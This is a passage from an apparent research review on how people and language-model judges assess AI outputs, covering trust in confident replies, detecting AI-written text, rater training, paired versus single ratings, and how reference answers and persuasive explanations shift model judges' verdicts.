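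When a reply opened with near-certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test on multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its near-certain replies in English and about 15% in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a person relies on a near-certain reply that is wrong, which was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

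The products are rough because one rate comes from geography and the other from exam questions. It is also reasonable to trust a source that is right 85% of the time. The Llama results are more worrying because those models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or hesitant. On the exam questions, the likelihood ratio of a confident tone was therefore close to 1, so the tone should not have affected anyone's trust.

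Participants had a familiar kind of question but no answer to check, and nothing in the output could help them tell a right answer from a wrong one. The experiment therefore measures people's threshold for accepting an answer, but can't measure how well they judge whether it is correct. Their threshold was lower in Japanese than in English. The models hedged more in Japanese, but the same people were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in that language, which cancelled much of the protection from the extra hedging.

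Hedging may fail simply because people don't notice a slight change of wording. In *But it sounded confident*, an experiment on medical advice from a chatbot, confident or tentative phrasing had only a limited effect, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. This is consistent with Hosking and colleagues, whose instructions changed the tone enough for a separate group of raters to notice.

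### Subjects the rater doesn't know

A rater who has never studied a subject is closer to an evaluator who has never seen an authentic example. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public multiple-choice questions with an AI's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from ten subjects, some at professional level, and earlier work had found that people without the relevant training do little better than chance on such questions. Another group did the same with short trivia questions, which is a milder test because people know what a trivia answer looks like.

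People overestimated the AI's accuracy. The two models that answered the multiple-choice questions were right only 55% and 50% of the time on the selected items. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

The probability that a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did. Steyvers and colleagues therefore had the models write explanations in three degrees of certainty, and picked the version that matched the model's internal probability. People were then better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. They hadn't learned any law or chemistry, but the explanations now included information about the answer's reliability, which a rater can use without knowing the subject. The method is only as good as the model's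 own estimate, and it doesn't help with wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability.

Most people have been ill but few have been trained to diagnose, and their experience appears to help them catch only some errors in medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, participants generally recognised accurate advice and often caught inaccurate advice, but were more likely to miss errors about conditions that were ambiguous or seemed low-risk. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a less reassuring MIT study, in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than clinicians' ones, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong.

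### Ratings with no right answer

In all these experiments, somebody knew or could find out whether an output was right. Nobody can do so for much of the feedback collected for RLHF. For example, one rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" on separate occasions, and gave it 10 out of 100, then 50, then 100.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had no correct scores to compare ratings against, so it tested whether each person scored similar items consistently. It used two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful a request was. A program found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

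By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Some PluriHarms pairs weren't equivalent, so part of the difference could be reasonable. But among the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to mean the same thing, 17% still differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

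Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention doesn't seem to fully explain it. They think that people often have no opinion until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the wording brings to mind. They examined 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and attributed 57% to the rater having no real preference and 32% to a preference made up on the spot. These classifications were their own judgement and covered only cases already found to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings fail to reflect a real preference.

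These raters' scores vary from one occasion to the next. Using enough raters can average out random variation, but not a systematic difference in how they score. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also scored requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests.

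There is no independent verdict on which version was better, so the 18.6% can't be read as the share of labels that were wrong. Removing any group of raters would flip some close votes. A filter for consistency may also tend to keep severe raters simply because someone who gives nearly everything 95 can hardly be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

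The raters lack a definition of what the scale should measure, which is a different problem from lacking an answer or being unfamiliar with a class of exchanges. They have seen plenty of greetings and could ask an engineer how dangerous a request about reactors is, but no engineer can supply the correct number between 0 and 100. A reference would help only after someone had defined the scale. Checking self-consistency is still useful, because a person who rates the same exchange both 10 and 100 can't be right both times, but a consistent rater can still be wrong.

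## Experiments on training raters and showing outputs side by side

Labelled examples can make raters better at telling outputs apart, and correcting their answers as they go seems to help more. Most experiments on this ask people whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Participants in these tests have been reading the genuine kind of text (human writing) since childhood and are unfamiliar only with the forgeries (AI writing).

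### Three quick kinds of training

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested 1,950 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read five passages of just over 100 words, all from one genre (stories, local news or recipes), and decided whether a person or a machine had written each one. Without training, people who saw texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw texts by its much larger successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

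The workers' explanations suggest that they focused on the wrong features. In a sample of 150, comments about spelling, tone and other matters of form were nearly twice as common as comments about meaning, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Workers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a person or a machine. Many also underestimated what a machine could write. One worker, reading a story by GPT-3, thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son.

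Clark and colleagues then gave new groups of workers short training before the GPT-3 test. One group read in their instructions that repetition and factual errors could be useful clues, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Another practised on three examples, guessing whether a human or a machine had written each text and then seeing the right answer with an explanation. A third practised on three pairs, each with a human and a machine text that began from the same prompt. Everyone then judged single texts, so the experiment tested pairs only as training, not as a way of judging.

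| Training | Accuracy | AI texts called machine-written | Human texts called machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Labelled examples | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Paired texts | 53% | 50% | 45% |

The last column is calculated from how often workers answered "human", assuming that half of the texts were human-written. Only the labelled examples produced a statistically significant gain overall, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The gain was largest for stories, where accuracy rose from 48% to 57%.

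The paired texts mostly made workers more suspicious. Workers who saw the pairs called AI texts machine-written about 15 percentage points more often than untrained workers did, but they also called human texts machine-written about 10 points more often. Workers' ability to tell the two apart, measured as d′, rose from roughly zero to 0.3 after the labelled examples, but to only 0.1 after the pairs or the instructions. Confidence rose more than skill, with untrained workers choosing "definitely" for 50% of their answers, compared with 65% for workers trained on labelled examples.

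Three examples may simply be too few. Laubrock's language models hardly benefited from two labelled texts either, but most improved with 16.

### Why a few people do much better

Later studies have mostly found that people still can't tell AI text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated news texts, and their average ratings of the two kinds differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Texts from small models with 7 billion parameters fooled people as well as texts from GPT-4o did.

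Having read many genuine examples professionally doesn't seem to help people much in telling them from AI outputs. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows couldn't tell AI-written personal statements from those of real applicants. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice from expert advice. University lecturers did slightly better than chance, recognising 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. These samples are small.

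Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five people who are very good at recognizing AI-written articles. They paid freelancers $2 an article to judge whether English non-fiction articles, half of them by AI, were AI-written and to explain each verdict in a paragraph. In the first batch of 60 articles, the five, who regularly used chatbots for writing and editing, on average caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.3). Four other people, who didn't use chatbots or didn't use them for writing, caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52% (d′ of about 0.1), though they were nearly as confident as the five. The majority vote of the five misclassified one of 300 articles.

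The task was in some ways easier than Clark and colleagues', since the articles were several times longer and raters were paid enough to spend several minutes on each. But the four weaker raters had the same articles and pay, and still scored close to chance.

Selection explains part of the result. Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers, one of whom did almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people with a similar background and tested them on five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of the ten passed, and four of those went on to judge at least 54 of the first 60 articles correctly. These four and the first freelancer became the five experts, so they don't represent everyone who edits with a chatbot, but their skill is real, because someone guessing would almost never get 54 out of 60. On the four later batches, which weren't used to select them,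 they individually caught 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones.

Feedback during the test can't explain their skill, because Russell and colleagues gave none. Feedback does improve detection, however. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. Both passages continued the same human text, one in the original author's words and the other in GPT-4o's. A randomly chosen group saw the right answer after each pair but wasn't told which features to look for. This group was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who got no feedback. By the formula for paired choice, those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.2. The feedback group's odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each pair.

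Without feedback, people tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. They also seem to have expected AI prose to be static and heavy with nouns, as many of Laubrock's models did. Several people were wrong most of the time, and the group did worse than chance when it was most certain. Feedback largely removed both problems, and it can even correct someone who mistakes a sign of AI writing for a sign of human writing, or the reverse.

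It is less clear whether exposure alone would produce experts. Milička and colleagues found no significant link between how often people used AI and how well they did. One of Russell and colleagues' weaker raters used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), which may reflect practice with forgeries or general alertness.

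A likely explanation is that editing chatbot drafts gives editors labelled practice. An editor knows where each draft came from, so after a few hundred drafts she knows roughly how often an AI uses a word such as "testament" and how often people do. She needs both rates to estimate a likelihood ratio, and the surgeons and therapists may have known only the rate for people. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomly assigning people to months of editing.

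The skill is also hard to pass on in writing. Russell and colleagues turned the experts' clues into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o. Its detection rate rose only from 71% to 76%, and it wrongly flagged slightly more human articles. Written instructions had a similarly small effect on Clark and colleagues' workers.

Learned cues can fail when a new model writes the text. One expert caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. That expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them freely. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues on the experts' list, the same expert caught none of the resulting articles. The other four experts still caught most of them, perhaps because they relied on different features.

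### Learning an agreed standard

A trainer can tell raters whether they guessed a text's author correctly, because authorship is a matter of fact. Before training raters to judge quality, someone has to decide what each score means. Employers face this problem when several people assess staff or job candidates, and many address it with frame-of-reference training.

The trainer explains each quality the raters will score, such as decisiveness, and describes behaviour that deserves a low, middling or high score. The raters then watch the same recorded case and score it separately. They discuss their scores, and the trainer reveals the target score and the reasons for it. The target scores usually come from a panel of experienced raters. A session can take less than an hour.

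Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined the results of over four times as many studies as an earlier meta-analysis and concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate, meaning closer to the experts' scores. The size of the improvement depended on the measure, and one of the largest was in Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores across the people assessed. Giving everyone one point too many doesn't change this correlation, so the raters probably got better at telling stronger performances from weaker ones, and not just at setting the pass mark.

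Practice seems to be important. *Rater training* compared parts of the method with a carefully designed control group and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. The benefit can also last. In *Frame of reference rater training issues*, trained raters could still be more accurate after two weeks. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) likewise found that trained raters' scores were closer to the experts' than a control group's were.

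This evidence is encouraging for people who rate AI outputs, but it comes from rating employees, where experienced assessors exist. If the experts are wrong, the training will teach raters the same mistake. Five raters who have all learned to give an evasive answer 4 out of 5 will agree perfectly, even if it deserves 2. For an unprecedented class of outputs, a panel could still agree on target scores, but it would have no genuine cases to check them against.

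Agreeing on a standard can still remove disagreement that has nothing to do with skill. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged whether edits made scientific sentences claim more than the evidence allowed. Each pair agreed on about 85% of the main set. But on 46 edits that only made sentences longer, one annotator said that 32 claimed more, while the other two hardly ever said so. The written guidelines didn't specify whether a more precise description counts as a bigger claim. A trainer could have settled this in a few minutes, and the three would then have agreed more often, even if the trainer had chosen the worse rule.

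### One at a time or side by side

Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people distinguished human from AI text more accurately when they saw one of each than when they judged single texts. The formula for paired choice predicts such a gain even if people learn nothing from the pairs.

Comparing outputs in pairs can take more effort than the results justify. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six ways of collecting human opinions. Two were interviews and written comments. The other four produced rankings of eight short texts, two from each of four language models, that answered a question about why an organisation conducts listening tests. Raters could check the answers against the passage they were supposed to be based on. Five people used each ranking method.

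| Method | Average time | People needed to compare the eight texts | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each text | 26 minutes | 13 | €69 |
| Answer yes or no to each criterion | 33 minutes | 160 | €1,044 |
| Pick the best and worst of four | 38 minutes | 153 | €1,170 |
| Choose between two, for all 28 pairs | 61 minutes | 187 | €2,297 |

All four methods ranked GPT-4 first overall and Mistral 7B last. The order in between varied, with Llama 2 beating the German model Luminous under three methods and losing to it in the paired comparison. The estimates of how many people each method needs are very uncertain, because they come from groups of five. The difference in time is easier to trust, since comparing eight texts in pairs takes 28 comparisons, and each text appears in seven of them.

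Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. Tiredness can also affect verdicts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 items and people increasingly answered "fake", but few can have got that far, since participants averaged only about two judgements each.

Popp and colleagues also checked the rankings against a computer measure of how similar each text was to a reference answer. The rankings from all four methods correlated strongly with this measure, and those from scoring single texts correlated at least as strongly as those from choosing between pairs. But the researchers had used the same measure to pick each model's worst text, which probably strengthened the correlations. With only eight texts, the experiment can't show that either format is more accurate.

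Schools also use pairs in comparative judgement, where teachers repeatedly choose the better of two essays and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. The teachers don't need a detailed mark scheme, though they have usually read many essays of the same kind. The standard reliability figure measures how well the choices fit a single order. If all the teachers preferred long essays, their choices would fit one order very well, but that order would partly reflect length. To turn the order into grades, teachers also have to include some essays whose grades they already know.

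### How votes can follow style

Researchers often test a model judge by counting how often it agrees with recorded preferences between pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues asked how much of that agreement a program could achieve without assessing whether the answers were any good. Their program used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting, short strings of characters and the number of hedging words. It learned from some of the preferences in each collection and predicted the rest, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

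| Collection | Source of the preferences | Preferences predicted from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the builders made each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the builders made each pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the builders made each pair | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues say the range of 55% to 67% covers five public collections, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no figure for paired comparisons.

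On MT-Bench, a judge who agreed with 70% of the human votes would be 20 points better than a coin flip but less than 3 points better than a program that ignores meaning. This doesn't prove that the voters were judging style, because better chatbots may write longer, neater answers that are also more often right. People who judged only content would then produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. Strings of characters can also carry a little vocabulary, so the program may have used some content.

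Showing outputs side by side does not automatically prevent this problem, because a comparison cancels only the errors that affect both answers equally. If a grader prefers bullet points and only one answer has them, her error may decide the vote, and other graders with the same taste will agree with her.

Pairs also don't seem much worse than single scores. Chen and colleagues warn that the collections looked sounder in their tests on single answers than in their paired tests, but they compared a chance-corrected figure for single answers with a raw percentage for pairs. When both are corrected for chance, surface form predicts MT-Bench at 0.30 for single answers and 0.35 for pairs, but RewardBench at 0.30 for single answers and 0.25 for pairs.

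Style cues are hard to remove. RewardBench tried to stop long answers from winning by limiting the length of the preferred ones, but now always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench presents every pair at three levels of style, so style predicts the preferred answer much less well. The cues also vary between collections. In the only two cases where Chen and colleagues could train the program on one collection and test it on another, its chance-corrected agreement was just 0.16 and 0.11.

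### Agreement without accuracy

Raters can agree more with one another without being more accurate. Among Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 groups, workers who read instructions and then judged stories agreed with one another most, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.11 and their accuracy was 50%.

High agreement is more persuasive, but it has the same limitation. The human verdicts in *Beyond Case Law* came from two of its authors, who judged whether GPT-4o had answered questions about Korean fire-safety law correctly. They had no special legal training, but they could see the National Fire Agency's official reply and the relevant provisions beside each answer. Their verdicts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 95% of the answers if each of them passed about 72%.

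Where two graders disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the average error rate of these two was at least 2% or 3%. It could be higher, because they worked from the same official replies and could have made the same mistakes. For example, South Korea reorganised its fire-safety codes in 2022, and if an official reply relied on a rule that had since changed, both graders could have rejected a correct answer.

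It is still plausible that the graders were usually right, since comparing an answer with an official reply is much easier than working out the law. But all the authors, including the graders, had already reviewed the questions and official replies while matching them to the statutes, so the graders weren't typical outsiders. Nobody graded the same answers without the official replies, so the kappa of 0.88 doesn't measure how much those replies improved the verdicts.

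## Experiments on model judges with and without a correct answer

Researchers can give a model judge a correct answer, then take it away and run the judge again on the same outputs. This is hard to do with people, who remember what they have read. In these experiments, a correct answer helped most on questions the judge couldn't answer itself. The experiments mostly test the effect of lacking a reference answer, rather than of never having seen an authentic example, since the judges have probably read plenty of accounting and mathematics. A judge that can't answer the question is closer to a bookkeeping grader who doesn't know IFRS 16, the accounting standard for leases.

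### Questions the judge can't answer

The most detailed experiment is in *No Free Labels*, the source of the question about Abigail's telephones. Krumdick and colleagues used 160 questions on business and finance and 40 on maths and reasoning from MT-Bench, a public test for chatbots. Six language models answered every question, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

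Five of the six models then acted as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, often failed to produce a verdict in the required format. In some tests, the judge had to mark a single answer correct or incorrect. In others, it saw one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed.

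The judges worked with no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or one written by a person. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Task | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, questions GPT-4o could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairs, questions GPT-4o could not answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
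| Single answers, questions GPT-4o could answer | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single answers, questions GPT-4o could not answer | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o did poorly without a reference when judging pairs from questions it could not answer. It apparently did worse with its own answer as the reference, but did well with a human-written one. The other four judges also improved greatly on such questions when they had a human-written answer. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from −0.08, slightly worse than chance, to 0.75.

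A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. Across all the single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.47 without any.

The human graders had the same reference answers on screen, and their guidelines told them to grade as if the reference were correct. The high kappas therefore show that a model judge and a person reach similar verdicts when given the same reference, and they would stay high even if both followed a mistake in it. The financial professionals had checked their references, but small errors remained. One worked answer uses an appraised value about $5,750 lower than the value in its own question, although this doesn't change the final percentage.

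### Why the pairs look easier

Kappas are mostly higher for pairs than for single answers, but this doesn't show that comparing answers makes a model a better judge. Every pair contained exactly one correct answer, so the judge only had to find it. The theory's formulas give a judge with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold a kappa of about 0.38 on single answers, if half of them are correct, and 0.52 on such pairs.

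The two tests also use different material. A question that all six models answered correctly, or all answered incorrectly, can't supply a pair. The two answers in a pair come from different models and, as Krumdick and colleagues point out, can differ greatly in quality, which makes the choice easier.

Hard questions produce fewer correct answers, and a judge that accepts nearly everything scores worse when few answers are correct. This could explain part of the drop in single grading on questions the judge can't answer. It can't explain GPT-4o's drop from 0.78 to 0.30 on pairs, because every pair had exactly one correct answer.

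### How often a reference has to be right

Krumdick and colleagues also tested faulty references. A "wrong" reference was a human-written answer that people had edited to reach a false conclusion while keeping its style. A "random" reference was the answer to a different question. The next table combines the results for all five judges. It covers only the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, because they also wanted to test its correct answers as references.

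| Reference | All these questions | Judge could answer | Judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how reliable references must be to help on average. Suppose a share p of them are correct and work as well as the human-written ones, while the rest do as much harm as the wrong ones. They match having no reference when

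0.69p + 0.21(1 − p) = 0.46

which gives p = 0.25/0.48, or about 52%. A set of references would therefore have to be right a little over half the time to beat none.

The calculation assumes that the kappa for a mixed set is the weighted average of the kappas for its parts. That isn't strictly true, because kappa corrects for chance using the overall shares of accepted and rejected answers. With random references, for example, the overall kappa is 0.50, which is higher than the kappa for either part (0.47 and 0.09). Sampling error also makes the break-even point uncertain. If the kappa without references varies across its reported range of 0.38 to 0.54 and the other two stay fixed, the break-even point varies from 35% to 69%.

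The average also combines two very different groups of questions. For questions the judge could answer, the same calculation gives a break-even of 65%, because a wrong reference can override a judgement that would have been right. For questions it could not answer, the judge did no worse with a wrong reference than with none (0.24 against 0.22). Someone who knows that a judge is weak on a subject can therefore accept less reliable references.

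Real references can come close to the break-even point. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references for its maths and reasoning questions. They found that 15 either were wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning. One reference, because of a sign error, gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3. If all 15 were as harmful as the deliberately wrong references, the full set would raise kappa only from 0.46 to about 0.51. The true gain may be larger, since some of the 15 had the right final answer.

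Wrong references mostly made judges reject correct answers. The prompt told the judge that the reference was always correct, so many of these rejections followed the instructions. Sometimes the judge overruled the reference instead. When one reference swapped the definitions of annuities and IRAs, two American retirement products, GPT-4o detected the swap and graded the answer correctly. But judges can't be relied on to do this. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee et al., 2026) found that scores become unreliable when a reference conflicts with what the judge model learned in training.

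Checking a reference appears to matter more than having a person write it. GPT-4o's confirmed answers worked nearly as well as the human-written ones, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend at least checking model-written references. This is probably much cheaper than having people write the references.

### A judge's own answer as the reference

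When no reference is available, a developer can have the judge answer the question first and then compare the output with that answer. The share of correct references then equals the judge's accuracy on the questions, so by the break-even estimate, this should help judges that answer more than about half of the questions correctly.

The results of Krumdick and colleagues fit this only loosely. GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 each answered between 50% and 70% of the 200 questions correctly, and all four agreed more closely with people when judging single answers if they used their own references. Yi 1.5 answered about 42% correctly, and its kappa was 0.37 with its own references and 0.38 without them. But when the researchers reworded the prompt, using its own references raised Yi's kappa from 0.22 to 0.40.

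Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested the method on 11 judges. Three weaker models answered questions from 21 tasks, and each judge decided whether the answers were correct. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, the judge's own answer helped once the judge scored above about 50% on the exam. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. It is close to 52% partly by luck, because they used the F1 score rather than kappa. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted.

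The same study shows how easily researchers can overestimate the importance of a judge's own knowledge. On MMLU Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91% when judging questions it could answer itself and 35% on the others. But weaker models also tend to get the easier questions right, and all 11 judges called answers correct too often, by 11 to 22 percentage points. A judge with this bias gets a high F1 score wherever most answers are correct. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for this, answering and judging were only weakly correlated, with a correlation below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases.

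Using the judge's own answer as a reference raised these correlations by 0.35 on average. The method makes an increase almost inevitable, since a judge that compares everything with its own answer will usually be right when that answer is right. The increase is still useful to developers, who can then choose a judge by its results on exams with answer keys, which judging tasks often lack.

A judge's own wrong answers may be more harmful as references than the ones Krumdick and colleagues edited by hand. An edited error rarely matches the error in the output, so it mostly makes the judge reject correct answers. Other models are more likely to share a mistake the judge makes itself, and then the reference appears to confirm the wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves than from other models. The gap was especially large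 when judges had no reference or only their own, and human-written references reduced it.

### References for open-ended requests

Unlike a lease calculation, which has one right figure, a request for a summary or a polite email has many good answers, so a reference is only an example of one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether such an example still helps a judge. They ran 11 openly released judges on five collections of paired outputs and counted how often each judge preferred the same output as people did. GPT-4o, which was generally stronger than the judges, wrote the references.

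| Prompt and reference | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Short prompt, judge's own reference | 73.3% |
| Same short prompt, GPT-4o's reference | 74.0% |
| Detailed prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Detailed prompt on how to use a reference, GPT-4o's reference | 79.1% |

Replacing the judge's own reference with one from GPT-4o made almost no difference when the prompt contained little guidance on how to use it. The gain came when the prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference, compare how well each output matched it, and mark down material that went beyond it. The 5.4-point difference between the two detailed prompts is the fair measure of the benefit.

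Weaker judges generally gained more from the references. With the detailed prompts, Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and one Qwen model fell by almost a point. GPT-4o's references may have given the stronger judges little new information, since human-edited references improved even frontier judges on one of the harder collections. Some of the agreement may also reflect style, as Chen and colleagues warned about the human votes in MT-Bench, one of the five collections.

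The wording of the prompt still matters with newer judges. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI assistance for language teachers, compared three prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. When the prompt included a reference and asked for a direct verdict, the judges agreed with human raters about as well as they did with a plain prompt, or slightly better. When it included a reference and asked for step-by-step reasoning, they did worse than with the plain prompt. The comparison covers only 48 tasks.

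References can also improve training. Shi and colleagues first trained a Llama model on 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. The Llama model then wrote five answers to each request, judged them in pairs, and was trained to prefer its best answer to its worst. Its final score on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 73.1 when it judged with DeepSeek's answer as a reference, compared with 67.5 when it judged without one. The references cost about $40. With references from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, the gain was only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 points on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

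Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so these scores don't show directly whether people would prefer the results. Both models that the researchers trained improved substantially in coding and maths, but one improved less in creative work. This fits the conclusion of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) that references help when only one answer is acceptable but do harm when many are.

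### Too generous without an answer

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in three languages that judges tend to accept too many wrong answers when they lack a reference. Adding the correct answer to the prompt changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. Where people had graded a sample of the same outputs, the changes generally brought the judge's verdicts closer to the human grades. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them. The comparison shows how many wrong answers the judge would otherwise accept, and only the sample needs references.

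Scores on a scale have the same tendency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models, three of them specially trained as judges, rate answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time. The ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, apparently because most answers look good when the judge has no better answer to compare them with.

An explanation makes a judge even more lenient. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer. It had no reference answer, but the image contained the evidence. The researchers changed only the text that came with the answer. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

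| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more lenient, accepting more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Their criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average. Average d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose by only 0.04 to 0.09, which could be chance. The judges missed many more errors, but accuracy hardly reflected this, falling by less than two points.

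Cai and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have this effect. Generic filler made the judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation that belonged to a different question made them much stricter (the criterion rose by 0.95). So the explanation had to support the particular answer. On average, 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than a plain justification.

In a separate test on everyday photographs, adding a red box around the object named in the answer, even if it was the wrong object, made judges still less likely to reject wrong answers. They rejected 73.0% of wrong answers with no explanation, 57.5% with a plain justification, and 50.3% with both a justification and the box.

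Being able to answer the question only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. The judges answered 93% of 70 easy questions correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Krumdick and colleagues say that a judge needs either a correct reference or the ability to answer the question, but a judge with that ability may not use it.

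Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the main test, but explanations misled it on the photographs. Cai and colleagues also tested five warnings and instructions in the prompt. The most effective, telling the judge to decide conservatively, raised the average rejection of wrong answers by 25%, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 for another. Telling the judge to answer the question first raised the average by 13%.

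Because the shift was mainly in the criterion, calibration could undo much of it, but it wouldn't make these judges accurate. The average rejection rates with explanations imply a d′ of only about 0.6. By the formula for single items, even a perfectly placed threshold would give about 62% accuracy, compared with about 57% in the experiment. If some outputs came with explanations and others without, one threshold couldn't suit both.

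### When a new judge replaces an old one

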